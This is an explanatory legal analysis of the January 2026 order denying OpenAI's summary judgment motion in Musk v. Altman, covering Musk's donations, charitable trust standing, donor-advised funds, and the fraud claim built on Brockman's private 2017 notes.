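# The January 2026 Ruling That Sent Musk v. OpenAI to Trial

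## Musk's donations, his lawsuit and the question before the court

On 15 January 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, California, refused to end Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI before trial. She found real disputes of fact over whether Musk had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, and over whether its leaders had deceived him about that. The case went to trial in the spring, and on 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

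OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Musk left the board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The defendants in *Musk v. Altman* are Altman, Brockman, several OpenAI companies, and Microsoft, which invested billions of dollars in OpenAI's for-profit side. The written ruling, or January order, is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. It opens with a long statement of undisputed facts, though the two sides disagree about nearly everything those facts mean.

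### The founding terms and the money

In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he wanted someone other than Google to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can. He proposed that the technology belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and that the staff get "startup-like compensation if it works". In June he sent a fuller plan, in which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

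The certificate of incorporation followed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. It sets up a nonprofit whose specific purpose is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It states that the technology "will benefit the public", that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and that the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person". A later article dedicates the corporation's property "irrevocably" to these purposes and bars the use of its income and assets for private benefit.

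The phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" make the open-source clause looser than it first looks. The certificate names no donor and has no clause on subsidiaries, so it left open whether a donor could enforce the purposes and whether the nonprofit could move its work into a for-profit company under its control. In April 2020, while Musk was still paying the office rent, OpenAI amended the certificate to change "seek to open source" to "seek to distribute".

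Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. About $25 million of it came in five quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017, and the other $12.7 million paid for OpenAI's leased offices between September 2016 and September 2020. He stopped the quarterly payments in 2017, during a quarrel over OpenAI's structure. When he resigned from the board, he agreed to "continue to donate and advise", and he then gave just under $10 million more, all for office space. He made the last payment on 14 September 2020, almost four years before he filed the federal suit. He gave the money through a sponsoring charity and through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a charity legally owns while the donor advises where the money goes. OpenAI later emphasized that the donations had come through these intermediaries.

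Musk contends that he supplied roughly 60 per cent of OpenAI's early funding, according to New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) put total charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, which makes his share of the total a little under 30 per cent. Both figures can be correct if "early" means roughly the first two years.

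Many reports instead give $44 million or $45 million, figures that come from the parties' first statements. In his state-court *Complaint* (2024), Musk claimed "more than $44 million": over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, about $3.5 million in each of the next two years, and the rest by September 2020. Within a week, OpenAI (2024) replied in a blog post that it had raised "less than $45M from Elon" and more than $90 million from others. Fortune (2024) reported $44.6 million that October. After both sides had gone through the bank records and sworn testimony, the figure was $38 million. Gonzalez Rogers used it as an undisputed fact, and Musk gave roughly the same figure on the witness stand, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She did not explain the difference. The Republic reported $40 million plus four Tesla vehicles,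 so people may have counted different things, but the cars would not account for a gap of about $6 million.

Two larger figures also circulated, but neither is the amount Musk actually paid. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch, and Musk had promised by email to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". In 2023 he wrote on X that he had donated $100 million, a post that Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* mentions.

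### From five claims to twenty-six, and down again

Musk first sued in state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. He brought five claims, the first for breach of contract. He pieced together the alleged contract, which he called the "Founding Agreement", from the certificate and the 2015 emails because no single signed document contained it. He also asked the court to declare that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the case on 11 June 2024, one day before a hearing on the defendants' request to dismiss it.

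On 5 August, Musk sued again, this time in federal court. His *Complaint* (2024) made fifteen claims. Promissory fraud (making a promise with no intention of keeping it) now came first, breach of contract had dropped to sixth, and two racketeering claims were new. An amended version in November raised the total to 26 and added xAI as a second plaintiff.

When Musk asked the judge to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case ran, she asked why anyone would give $45 million without a written contract. His lawyer Marc Toberoff pointed to Musk's close relationship with Altman and to their emails and texts, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. She refused the request in March 2025 but offered an early trial on the core of the case. She wrote that the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028, in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating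 the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers denies Elon Musk’s motion for preliminary injunction v. OpenAI* (2025).

On 4 April 2025 the judge split the case into two phases. Phase one covers the claims about Musk's donations and the promises around them. She assigned the antitrust claims to phase two and put them on hold indefinitely, as Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. The unfair competition and false advertising claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk also ended up in phase two. The January order concerns only phase one.

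Over the same months she dismissed many of the 26 claims because, even if everything in them were true, they did not add up to a legal wrong. OpenAI listed thirteen, among them breach of an express contract, self-dealing, aiding and abetting fraud, and both racketeering claims. (The list includes a federal false-advertising claim that Gonzalez Rogers still counted among the phase-two claims in January, so thirteen may be one too many.)

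The only contract claim left was for breach of an implied-in-fact contract, an agreement that the parties never wrote down but that a court can infer from how they behaved. On 9 October 2025 Musk dropped that claim too and kept one for unjust enrichment, under which a party must give back a benefit it would be unfair to keep. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that he had "jettisoned his lead contract claim" for lack of evidence, but the judge had ordered him to choose between the two theories, so he had to drop one of them anyway. Still, it is telling that he dropped the one that required him to prove an actual agreement. His choice also meant losing a claim against Microsoft.

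### What a judge decides on summary judgment

OpenAI moved for summary judgment eight days later, and Microsoft filed its own motion. Summary judgment ends a claim before trial. Under the federal rules, a judge grants it when there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law favours the party asking for it. A fact is material if it could change the result, and a dispute about it is genuine if a reasonable jury could decide it either way.

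OpenAI had to go first, but it did not have to disprove Musk's claims, because he would carry the burden of proof at trial. It could pick an element he needed to prove, such as his reliance on a promise, and argue that he had no evidence for it. Musk then had to answer with specific evidence, such as emails, notes and sworn testimony, because the allegations in his complaint did not count as evidence at this stage. OpenAI quoted a federal appeals court to remind the judge that Musk's burden "is not a light one".

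The judge then reads both sides' filings in Musk's favour. Where a document has two reasonable meanings, she takes the one that helps him. She does this because OpenAI is asking her to deny Musk a trial, and a judge who decided on paper which witnesses to believe would be doing the jury's job. She therefore assumes that a jury would believe Musk's evidence and asks whether he could win on that assumption. If he could not, a trial would serve no purpose.

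A denial therefore means that Musk could win, but it is not a finding that he was right. At trial, the evidence is no longer read in his favour. He has to show that his version is more likely true than not, and jurors may read the same emails against him. The January order is worded with similar caution. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman's private notes from 2017 "could be read to suggest" that Brockman meant to deceive Musk.

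The judge did, however, decide OpenAI's arguments that were about law rather than fact. The main one was about standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. In a ruling no jury would revisit, she held that Musk had standing to bring the charitable trust claim, his theory that OpenAI had to hold his gifts for a specific charitable purpose.

### The hearing and the order

The best-known words from this stage of the case come from a 90-minute hearing on 7 January, not from the order. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. "This case is going to trial," she added, as The Republic reported. She did not formally rule at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), and she was still undecided about one of the claims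 against Microsoft. Her remark about the evidence also addressed only whether Altman and Brockman gave assurances, not whether those assurances were false when they gave them or whether Musk relied on them.

The written order came eight days later and disposed of seven claims.

| Claim | Against | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Survived | Musk has standing; dispute over whether he attached terms to his gifts |
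| Constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Survived | Rests on a duty arising from the alleged trust, and the trust claim survived |
| Fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Survived | Disputes over Musk's reliance and over when he discovered the alleged fraud |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Survived | Dispute over when he discovered the alleged wrong |
| Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft | Survived | Dispute over what Microsoft knew |
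| Tortious interference with contract | Microsoft | Fell | Depended on the contract claim that Musk had dropped |
| Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | Fell | No evidence that Microsoft got a benefit directly from Musk |

The unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI was perhaps the least expected of the claims that survived. OpenAI argued that Musk could not sue for fraud and also ask for his money back on a contract-like theory over the same conduct. Gonzalez Rogers thought the conduct was different: the fraud claim concerned what Altman and Brockman told Musk, while this one concerned an implied agreement that OpenAI allegedly failed to honour. OpenAI also argued that Musk had never expected payment for what he gave. She answered that this requirement applies to claims for the value of services, and his was not one. The result is somewhat awkward, because Musk had abandoned his claim for breach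 of an implied contract in October, yet a claim built on an implied agreement went forward in January. The law allows this because in an unjust enrichment case the court itself imposes the obligation to repay, without finding that a contract existed.

Microsoft's wins on two of the three claims against it were of limited value. Musk's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that the interference claim could not stand without the contract. They had also conceded that the unjust enrichment claim used the same evidence as the aiding-and-abetting claim and sought the same relief. The judge removed the unjust enrichment claim partly because Musk could still get that relief if he won on aiding and abetting.

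Toberoff said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). His claim goes further than the judge, who found a dispute over the assurances and left it for trial. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and said it looked forward to showing that to a jury.

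The trial date moved twice. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers set it for 16 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025). By the January hearing it was 30 March, and by the time of the order it was late April. She confirmed jury selection for 27 April, with evidence to start no earlier than the next day, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026).

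Musk's fraud claims survived the January ruling but did not reach trial. On the Friday before jury selection, the judge granted his request to drop them to "streamline" the case. Two of the original 26 claims remained, according to Fortune (2026). The remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

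## Whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust he could enforce

Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion in March 2025, but she indicated that she might well block it later if Musk's donations turned out to have created a charitable trust, as Meyer (2025) reported in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*. Breach of charitable trust was therefore probably the most dangerous claim OpenAI faced.

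In the January order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the three elements of a charitable trust from California case law. The settlor, the person whose gift creates the trust, must show an intention to create it, the trust must have property, and its purpose must be charitable. On Musk's account, he was the settlor, his donations were the property, and OpenAI was the trustee, which owned the money but had to use it for the charitable purpose.

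There was no gift agreement, so Musk had to prove his intention from emails, OpenAI's founding papers and his own testimony. He also counted his time, advice and reputation among his contributions. OpenAI answered that a trust can hold only property, and that the Teslas he gave had gone to the four employees he named. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled only on the money he had donated.

### Whether a donor can sue at all

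Traditionally, a donor who had completed a gift could not sue over how the charity used it, even if the gift was in trust. CALI's casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* quotes Connecticut's highest court on this rule. The state attorney general was responsible for enforcement, acting for the public.

California loosened the rule in 1964. Three trustees of a college of osteopathic medicine had sued the other 23 to stop them from turning it into an ordinary medical school. The attorney general had decided that the plan would not hurt the public and declined to act. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964) let the three trustees sue anyway. He wrote that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity must use gifts for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also benefit the public. He added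 that attorneys general often don't know enough about a charity to notice misconduct, and have other work to do.

The plaintiffs in *Holt* were trustees, so the court did not have to decide whether donors could sue, but both sides in Musk's case quoted the opinion. Gonzalez Rogers cited Traynor's remark that donors have an interest of their own when they direct their gifts to certain purposes, but acknowledged that it was dicta, meaning the decision did not depend on it. OpenAI quoted his statement that only a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a "reversionary interest", a right to get the property back, may object to what a charity does with trust property. Musk had disclaimed any such right.

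The closest California case on donors is *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005). L.B. Research gave $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), under a signed agreement that set out the holder's qualifications. It later sued, alleging that UCLA had chosen someone unqualified, and the appeals court let the suit go ahead.

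Gonzalez Rogers overstated *L.B.* when she cited it as a case in which a donor won the right to enforce a charitable trust. In *L.B.*, Vogel held that the agreement was a conditional contract, not a trust, and that the foundation could sue under it. Vogel added that the foundation could also have sued if the gift had created a trust. That alternative conclusion helps Musk, but the court did not need it to decide the case, and the gift had detailed written terms.

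OpenAI read the case even more narrowly, arguing that *L.B.* helps only donors who can get their money back, and cited two federal trial-court rulings, from 2016 and 2025, that agreed. Gonzalez Rogers was right to reject that reading, because the donor in *L.B.* would have got nothing back if UCLA broke the terms. The money would have gone to the university's San Francisco medical school. OpenAI also cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California decision, for the rule that a settlor without a reversionary interest cannot sue. But according to LexPlug's summary of the case, the court ruled that a settlor could have standing to object to the trustees' accounts because he had reserved specific powers in the trust document. Both cases favour donors who put their rights in writing, which Musk had not done.

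Her main support was the Restatement of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of trust law, which courts often follow. Under the Second Restatement, from 1959, a person with a "special interest" in a charitable trust could sue to enforce it, but the settlor as such could not. The matching section of the Third Restatement, from 2012, lists the settlor among the people who may sue, and its commentary treats every settlor as having a special interest.

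OpenAI said that California had never adopted this change and that no California court had endorsed it. *Holt* relied on the Second Restatement, and a federal court applying state law must follow that law as it stands, without predicting how state judges might change it. The Third Restatement itself called settlor standing a "departure" from traditional doctrine.

Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts follow the Restatement as it develops and do not have to adopt each phrase separately. She relied on *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous v. Narcotics Anonymous World Services* (2022), where the California Court of Appeal wrote that the Third Restatement had "updated" the provision behind *Holt* and quoted the new version. But in that case, a group calling itself a region of Narcotics Anonymous had sued the trustee that manages the fellowship's literature. The court ruled that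 the group could not sue because it was not the settlor, and because the real settlor could revoke the trust at any time and so needed no help from outsiders. The court had no reason to decide whether the settlor of an irrevocable trust may sue.

Her conclusion is still reasonable. California's Probate Code adopts the common law of trusts, and the California Court of Appeal understood that to include later developments in the common law. But she cited no California decision that had let a donor sue based on the Third Restatement. Her ruling was therefore partly a prediction, and OpenAI could fairly have challenged it on appeal.

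Gonzalez Rogers gave two further grounds, both weaker. One was that Musk had a special interest because he had kept a right to advise the trust. But the agreements she cited gave him a right to advise his donor-advised funds, not OpenAI, the alleged trustee. The other was a California statute that lets a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in a charity's assets sue. OpenAI objected that the statute covers only California corporations, that it is a Delaware corporation, and that Musk had dropped his contract claim. In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers replied that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and worked mainly there. She then found that Musk had an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", a category the statute does not list.

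### The route through other charities

OpenAI also argued that Musk had never donated to it in the legal sense. For a payment toward the office rent in 2019, for example, Musk first gave the money to a donor-advised fund at a sponsoring charity, Vanguard's or Fidelity's. The sponsor then owned the money, and Musk could claim a tax deduction at once but could not take the money back. He advised the sponsor to grant it to OpenAI, and the sponsor did, though it was free to refuse.

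His earliest donations went through YC.org instead. OpenAI did not yet have its own tax exemption, so YC.org served as its fiscal sponsor, an exempt charity that accepts deductible gifts for a project and passes them on. A fiscal sponsor, too, must control the money. Musk donated this way on OpenAI's instructions, and YC.org assured him beforehand that it could pass the money on. Neither side found an occasion when YC.org or one of the funds failed to pass it on.

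OpenAI argued that each of these arrangements cut Musk's legal tie to the money. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which Philip Pinkert sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. Judges Smith and Bress (2022) explained why he could not sue in federal court. Article III of the Constitution requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Pinkert had given up ownership of the money and kept only the right to offer advice, which the sponsor could ignore. He did not allege that the sponsor had refused to listen to his advice, so it had not infringed that right.

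Gonzalez Rogers's first and best reason for distinguishing Musk's case from Pinkert's was that Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money, for breaking the terms of the gift, while Pinkert was suing his own fund over its fees. A donor may well accept a fund's fees when he signs up and still expect the final recipient to keep its word. Bress noted in a separate opinion that Pinkert had not alleged that anyone used misrepresentations to get him to open the fund, so a claim about broken assurances differs at least somewhat from the one the court rejected. However, OpenAI could say that no court had ever let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that finally received the money.

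She also reasoned that Musk, unlike Pinkert, was relying on a right he had kept and used, the right to advise the funds to donate to OpenAI. This is less convincing, because the funds followed his advice and so nobody infringed that right. On this point Musk's position looks much like Pinkert's.

Gonzalez Rogers's remaining ground came from the trial-court ruling in Pinkert's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2021). Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler had distinguished *L.B.* because the donor in that case made a restricted gift and sued to enforce the restriction, whereas Pinkert's gift had no restriction. Gonzalez Rogers treated this as covering Musk's "precise scenario", but it only partly matches, since the donor in *L.B.* paid UCLA's foundation directly. Beeler also read *Holt* strictly, as OpenAI did,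 and wrote that donors who part with control of their assets cannot complain about them later.

OpenAI also argued that Musk was not the settlor of any trust. Only an owner can put property into a trust, and Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org owned the money when it reached OpenAI, so if a trust existed, they were its settlors. Gonzalez Rogers replied in a one-sentence footnote that Musk is the settlor because he is the person who created the trust, which assumes the point in dispute. Her real reason seems to have been practical. She warned that a ruling for OpenAI would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". Donors do give a great deal through funds like Vanguard's and Fidelity's, and in substance this was Musk's money going where he wanted. It would also have been harsh to hold the YC.org route against him when OpenAI had chosen it. But he accepted a tax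 deduction on the terms that the money was no longer his, and Gonzalez Rogers never fully explains in the order how he could also set the terms on which someone else's money reached OpenAI.

### A specific purpose or a general gift

A donor who has the right to sue can enforce a trust only if one exists. Under the Third Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if the donor gives it for a specific purpose, "such as to support medical research", but not if the donor gives it for the charity's general purposes. The charity must still follow its own charter when it uses a general gift.

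Musk said he had attached two conditions to his donations, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these were just its own public commitments, which apply to every donation it receives. It cited the charity-law scholar Evelyn Brody, who reads the Restatement as covering restricted gifts to corporate charities but not gifts for their general purposes. It also pointed to its tax filings and audited accounts, which recorded no restricted gifts. OpenAI said Musk had access to these filings and never objected.

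The filings are weaker evidence than they look. The tax form's instructions define a donor's restriction as a limit narrower than the purposes in the charity's founding documents. A promise to stay open source and nonprofit would largely repeat those documents, so OpenAI could have left the line for such restrictions blank whether or not Musk had insisted on one. The accounts do make it less plausible that everyone understood at the time that the donations carried some additional condition.

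Gonzalez Rogers concluded that a condition on a gift can create a charitable trust even if it only requires what the charity already does. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though research is a large part of the hospital's work. She thought the same was true of a condition that a nonprofit, open-source organization stay nonprofit and open-source.

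The comparison with a hospital is imperfect. A gift to a hospital for research can't be spent on its other ordinary work, such as treating patients and training doctors, whereas Musk's conditions ruled out nothing that OpenAI was doing in 2016. They would matter only if OpenAI changed, which may be why a donor would want them. A charity can amend its charter, as OpenAI did in April 2020 when it removed the words "open source", but a condition attached to a gift would presumably survive the amendment.

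The more closely Musk's conditions matched the certificate of incorporation, the more his donations looked like general gifts. But the certificate's open-source clause was loose, so if he had demanded something firmer, he needed other evidence of it. In this part of the January order, the judge cites only Musk's own sworn testimony for the two conditions, which was enough to get past summary judgment.

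Musk's testimony at trial did not help his claim. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026 he acknowledged that no contract governed his donation, and said he had given on the basis of OpenAI's founding mission and his review of its charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. Many donors would probably say the same, and it is quite close to OpenAI's description of a general gift.

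### What she decided and what she left for trial

Gonzalez Rogers decided standing as a matter of law and left open whether Musk had attached the two conditions. But her ruling on standing could help him only if he had attached conditions. A settlor is someone who has created a trust, and if Musk attached no conditions, there was no trust and he was not a settlor.

Musk had another possible basis for a trust in California's charitable solicitations statute. It requires a charity to use donations for the purposes it declared when it asked for them. OpenAI argued that only the attorney general could enforce this duty, that the statute does not cover requests made to a charity's own members, and that Musk had been a member until he left the board. The January order does not resolve the point. Before the verdict, the two sides were still arguing over whether the jury should hear about the statute,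 MLex reported.

Constructive fraud, which survived with the trust claim, requires a relationship of trust between the parties, a breach of the resulting duty, reliance and harm. Musk said that the charitable trust created this relationship, so OpenAI argued that the constructive fraud claim should fail with the trust claim. The judge let both proceed. She discussed constructive fraud in two short paragraphs and did not explain why a trustee's duty to use money for charity would also be a duty to the donor, which Musk would have needed to establish had he taken this claim to trial.

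### Should donors be able to sue?

Supporters of donor lawsuits point out that often nobody else will sue. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on California law, argues that attorneys general have too few resources to make enforcing gifts a priority, and describes *L.B.* as the start of a move toward donor standing. Kenneth Karst, the scholar on whom *Holt* relied most, wrote in 1960 that a charity's own trustees are best placed to discover a breach and bring it to court. The same can be true of a large donor. Musk had been co-chair of OpenAI, had years of emails with its leaders, and could afford the lawyers. He also had no other obvious way to sue. He had applied for relator status, which lets a private person sue with the attorney general's permission, but had not received it. As OpenAI pointed out, California's highest court ruled in 2023 that former directors lack standing under the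 nonprofit statute.

But Karst was arguing for trustees, and he warned that charities need protection from "constant harassment by meddlesome individuals". Every lawsuit uses up money that donors meant for the mission. Iris Goodwin, another scholar of charity law, found in 2005 that nearly all modern American authorities denied donors standing to enforce a restricted gift unless the donors had expressly kept a right to get it back. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, told Meyer that a donor without a binding contract can't control a charity's choices, just as a parent can't choose a grown child's career.

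Musk knew more than any attorney general about what the founders had told each other, but he also owned a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI slowed down. Most of the charity's donations came from other people, some of whom may have been happy for it to raise money from investors, and a suit by one donor gives them no say in what the gifts were for.

The objections have less force when a charity has accepted a restriction in writing. The foundation in *L.B.* had a signed agreement, annual reports and a named alternative recipient, so UCLA knew what it was accepting and the court had terms to apply. A rule that let only donors like that sue would be narrower than the Third Restatement and would probably have excluded Musk. But it would also let a charity make promises by email to win a large gift and then defend itself by pointing to the lack of a signed agreement. The Philanthropy Roundtable's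 *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* points out that even a written gift agreement can be hard to enforce. The group, which campaigns for donors, has introduced a model bill in several states to give them standing.

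## The nonprofit assurances as evidence of fraud, and what Microsoft knew

Musk's fraud claim depended even more than his trust claim on the wording of a few emails. He said Altman and Brockman had deceived him with the nonprofit assurances, their statements to him in late 2017 and early 2018 that they supported keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could agree, largely because of notes Brockman wrote for himself at the time.

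### The break over a for-profit company

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders expected to need far more money than donors would give. On 12 July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that their plans would "ultimately require large amounts of capital". The next day Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee and his liaison to OpenAI, that Musk had said the nonprofit structure was right early on but might no longer be. OpenAI (2024) published both messages in a blog post about Musk's own for-profit plans. The text is only Brockman's account of what Musk said, but Musk's emails are consistent with it. When Brockman wrote to him on 21 July that a for-profit should start in 2018, Musk did not object and offered to talk through his own "tentative game plan".

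The founders then spent several weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. On 13 September Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Two days later his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh its stated public purpose. The founders called a PBC a "b-corp".

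Gonzalez Rogers's account of these talks is more favorable to Musk than the documents justify. She wrote, as an undisputed fact, that he insisted throughout on OpenAI remaining a "philanthropic endeavor". The phrase comes from notes of a September call, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes them at greater length. In the longer extract, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is a "B-corp or C-corp" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). He adds that the nonprofit should "still exist in some form". So he wanted a charitable purpose but planned to pursue it through a for-profit.

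The talks collapsed on 20 September. Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman that the proposed terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay".

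Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (Gonzalez Rogers dates this reply to the next day, but OpenAI's copy is time-stamped the same afternoon.) Musk heard the other September assurances through Zilis: Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure", and Altman was "great with keeping non-profit".

Nobody disputes that Altman and Brockman sent these messages, but the messages are short, give no time period, and do not rule out a for-profit subsidiary. Musk had demanded a firm commitment and received expressions of support. OpenAI adds that in early October Zilis explained what Musk meant by "commit": two more board seats for him, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a ban on recruiting staff away. OpenAI says they never agreed. If so, Musk had reason to know he did not have the commitment he wanted.

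### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's notes when the two sides exchanged evidence before trial. In an entry that Gonzalez Rogers dates to September 2017, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also worried that "accepting Elon's terms", apparently for the for-profit that Musk was still negotiating, would ruin "the economics". The entry is evidence that Brockman wanted to get rich, which gives him a motive, but it doesn't show whether he later lied to Musk about the nonprofit.

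The entry of 6 November is much more important. Brockman wrote it before and after a meeting with Musk, and it became Exhibit 161 at trial, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. After a breakfast with Sutskever, he recorded that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He went on:

- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"
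- "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- "the true answer is that we want him out"

He expected "a very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, and thought Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". After the meeting, he added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

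The line about a lie is less damaging in context. OpenAI published a longer version of the entry the day after the January order. In the paragraph after that line, Brockman drafts an alternative, saying that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". He seems to have been working out what he could honestly tell Musk, and to have decided against a promise he might break. By his own account, he and Sutskever then told Musk they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and "to fundraise there". Musk encouraged them to try, though he thought donors would "run to the hills" on hearing that OpenAI needed $10 billion.

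Brockman also wrote the entry about six weeks after the September assurances. It may reflect what he was already thinking in September, but he could equally have changed his mind by then.

OpenAI says that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for a "commitment", and thought it would be deceptive to accept them and then set up a for-profit without Musk's approval. The same entry partly supports this, because Brockman wrote that they would have preferred a b-corp but "prefer the non-profit to tesla". But OpenAI goes too far in saying that the preference for a b-corp "was not a secret". Brockman thought Musk could correctly accuse them of dishonesty about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him", which is hard to understand if Musk already knew. Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "maybe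 we should flip to a for profit".

On 31 January 2018, Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". This is probably Musk's best example of a misleading assurance, because Brockman sent it after writing those notes. But Brockman promised only to try, and in the same email he told Musk that people had a "very large appetite" for investing in OpenAI and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

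Meanwhile Musk wanted to bring OpenAI into Tesla. The founders were already discussing this on 6 November. The date of the email in which he proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" is less clear. Gonzalez Rogers describes it among the events of 2017 but later dates it to February 2018, the month Musk left the board. The proposal makes it difficult to believe that he would accept only an independent nonprofit. It does not mean that he would have accepted a for-profit run by Altman, or that Altman and Brockman were free to mislead him about one.

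### When a promise is a false statement of fact

To prove fraud under California law, Musk had to show that Altman or Brockman made a misrepresentation, knew it was false, and intended him to rely on it. He also had to show that he reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result.

Someone who makes a promise implies that he intends to keep it. If he doesn't, he has misrepresented a fact, his present intention, even though a statement about the future is usually not a statement of fact. Gonzalez Rogers took this rule from *Lazar v. Superior Court*, a 1996 California Supreme Court decision. Under it, Musk had to show that Altman and Brockman were insincere when they wrote to him. They committed no fraud if they sincerely supported the nonprofit in September 2017 and gave up on it later.

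OpenAI argued that there had been no promise, only "expressions of present feeling". That is not a complete answer, because if Altman was not enthusiastic, he made a false statement about his feelings. The better objection is that the assurances were vague. OpenAI cited a 1996 federal ruling that a man's statement that he was "committed" to a company was too vague to support a finding of fraud, and saying that one is "enthusiastic" arguably promises even less. When Gonzalez Rogers considered OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim in 2025, she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk had identified binding promises.

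In January the judge gave the vagueness objection little attention. She wrote that the statements concerned "a potential representation of fact", namely the existence and maintenance of the nonprofit structure, and that Brockman's notes could suggest an intent to deceive. These points were enough to send the fraud claim to trial.

The case against Altman was weaker. Gonzalez Rogers quoted none of his private writing from 2017 and inferred intent from Brockman's notes alone. In the longer extract, Altman tells Brockman and Sutskever on 6 November that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". He describes his own views as weakly held. This is some evidence that his enthusiasm for the nonprofit was shallow, but not that he was lying in September.

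The definition of fraud that Gonzalez Rogers quoted also covers concealment and failure to disclose. Brockman's notes arguably support a claim of concealment better than one of false promise, since he worried about hiding a wish, not about breaking his word. Silence is usually fraud only if a person has a duty to speak or has told a misleading half-truth, so Musk would also have had to prove one of those. The judge did not examine this theory, and Musk mainly alleged false promises.

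### Whether Musk believed them

Musk's testimony was the largest problem for his fraud claim. He testified before trial that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and that he suspected Altman and Brockman's "real goal was to create a closed-source maximum-profit entity". OpenAI argued that because Musk suspected he was being swindled, he was not relying on Altman and Brockman's assurances.

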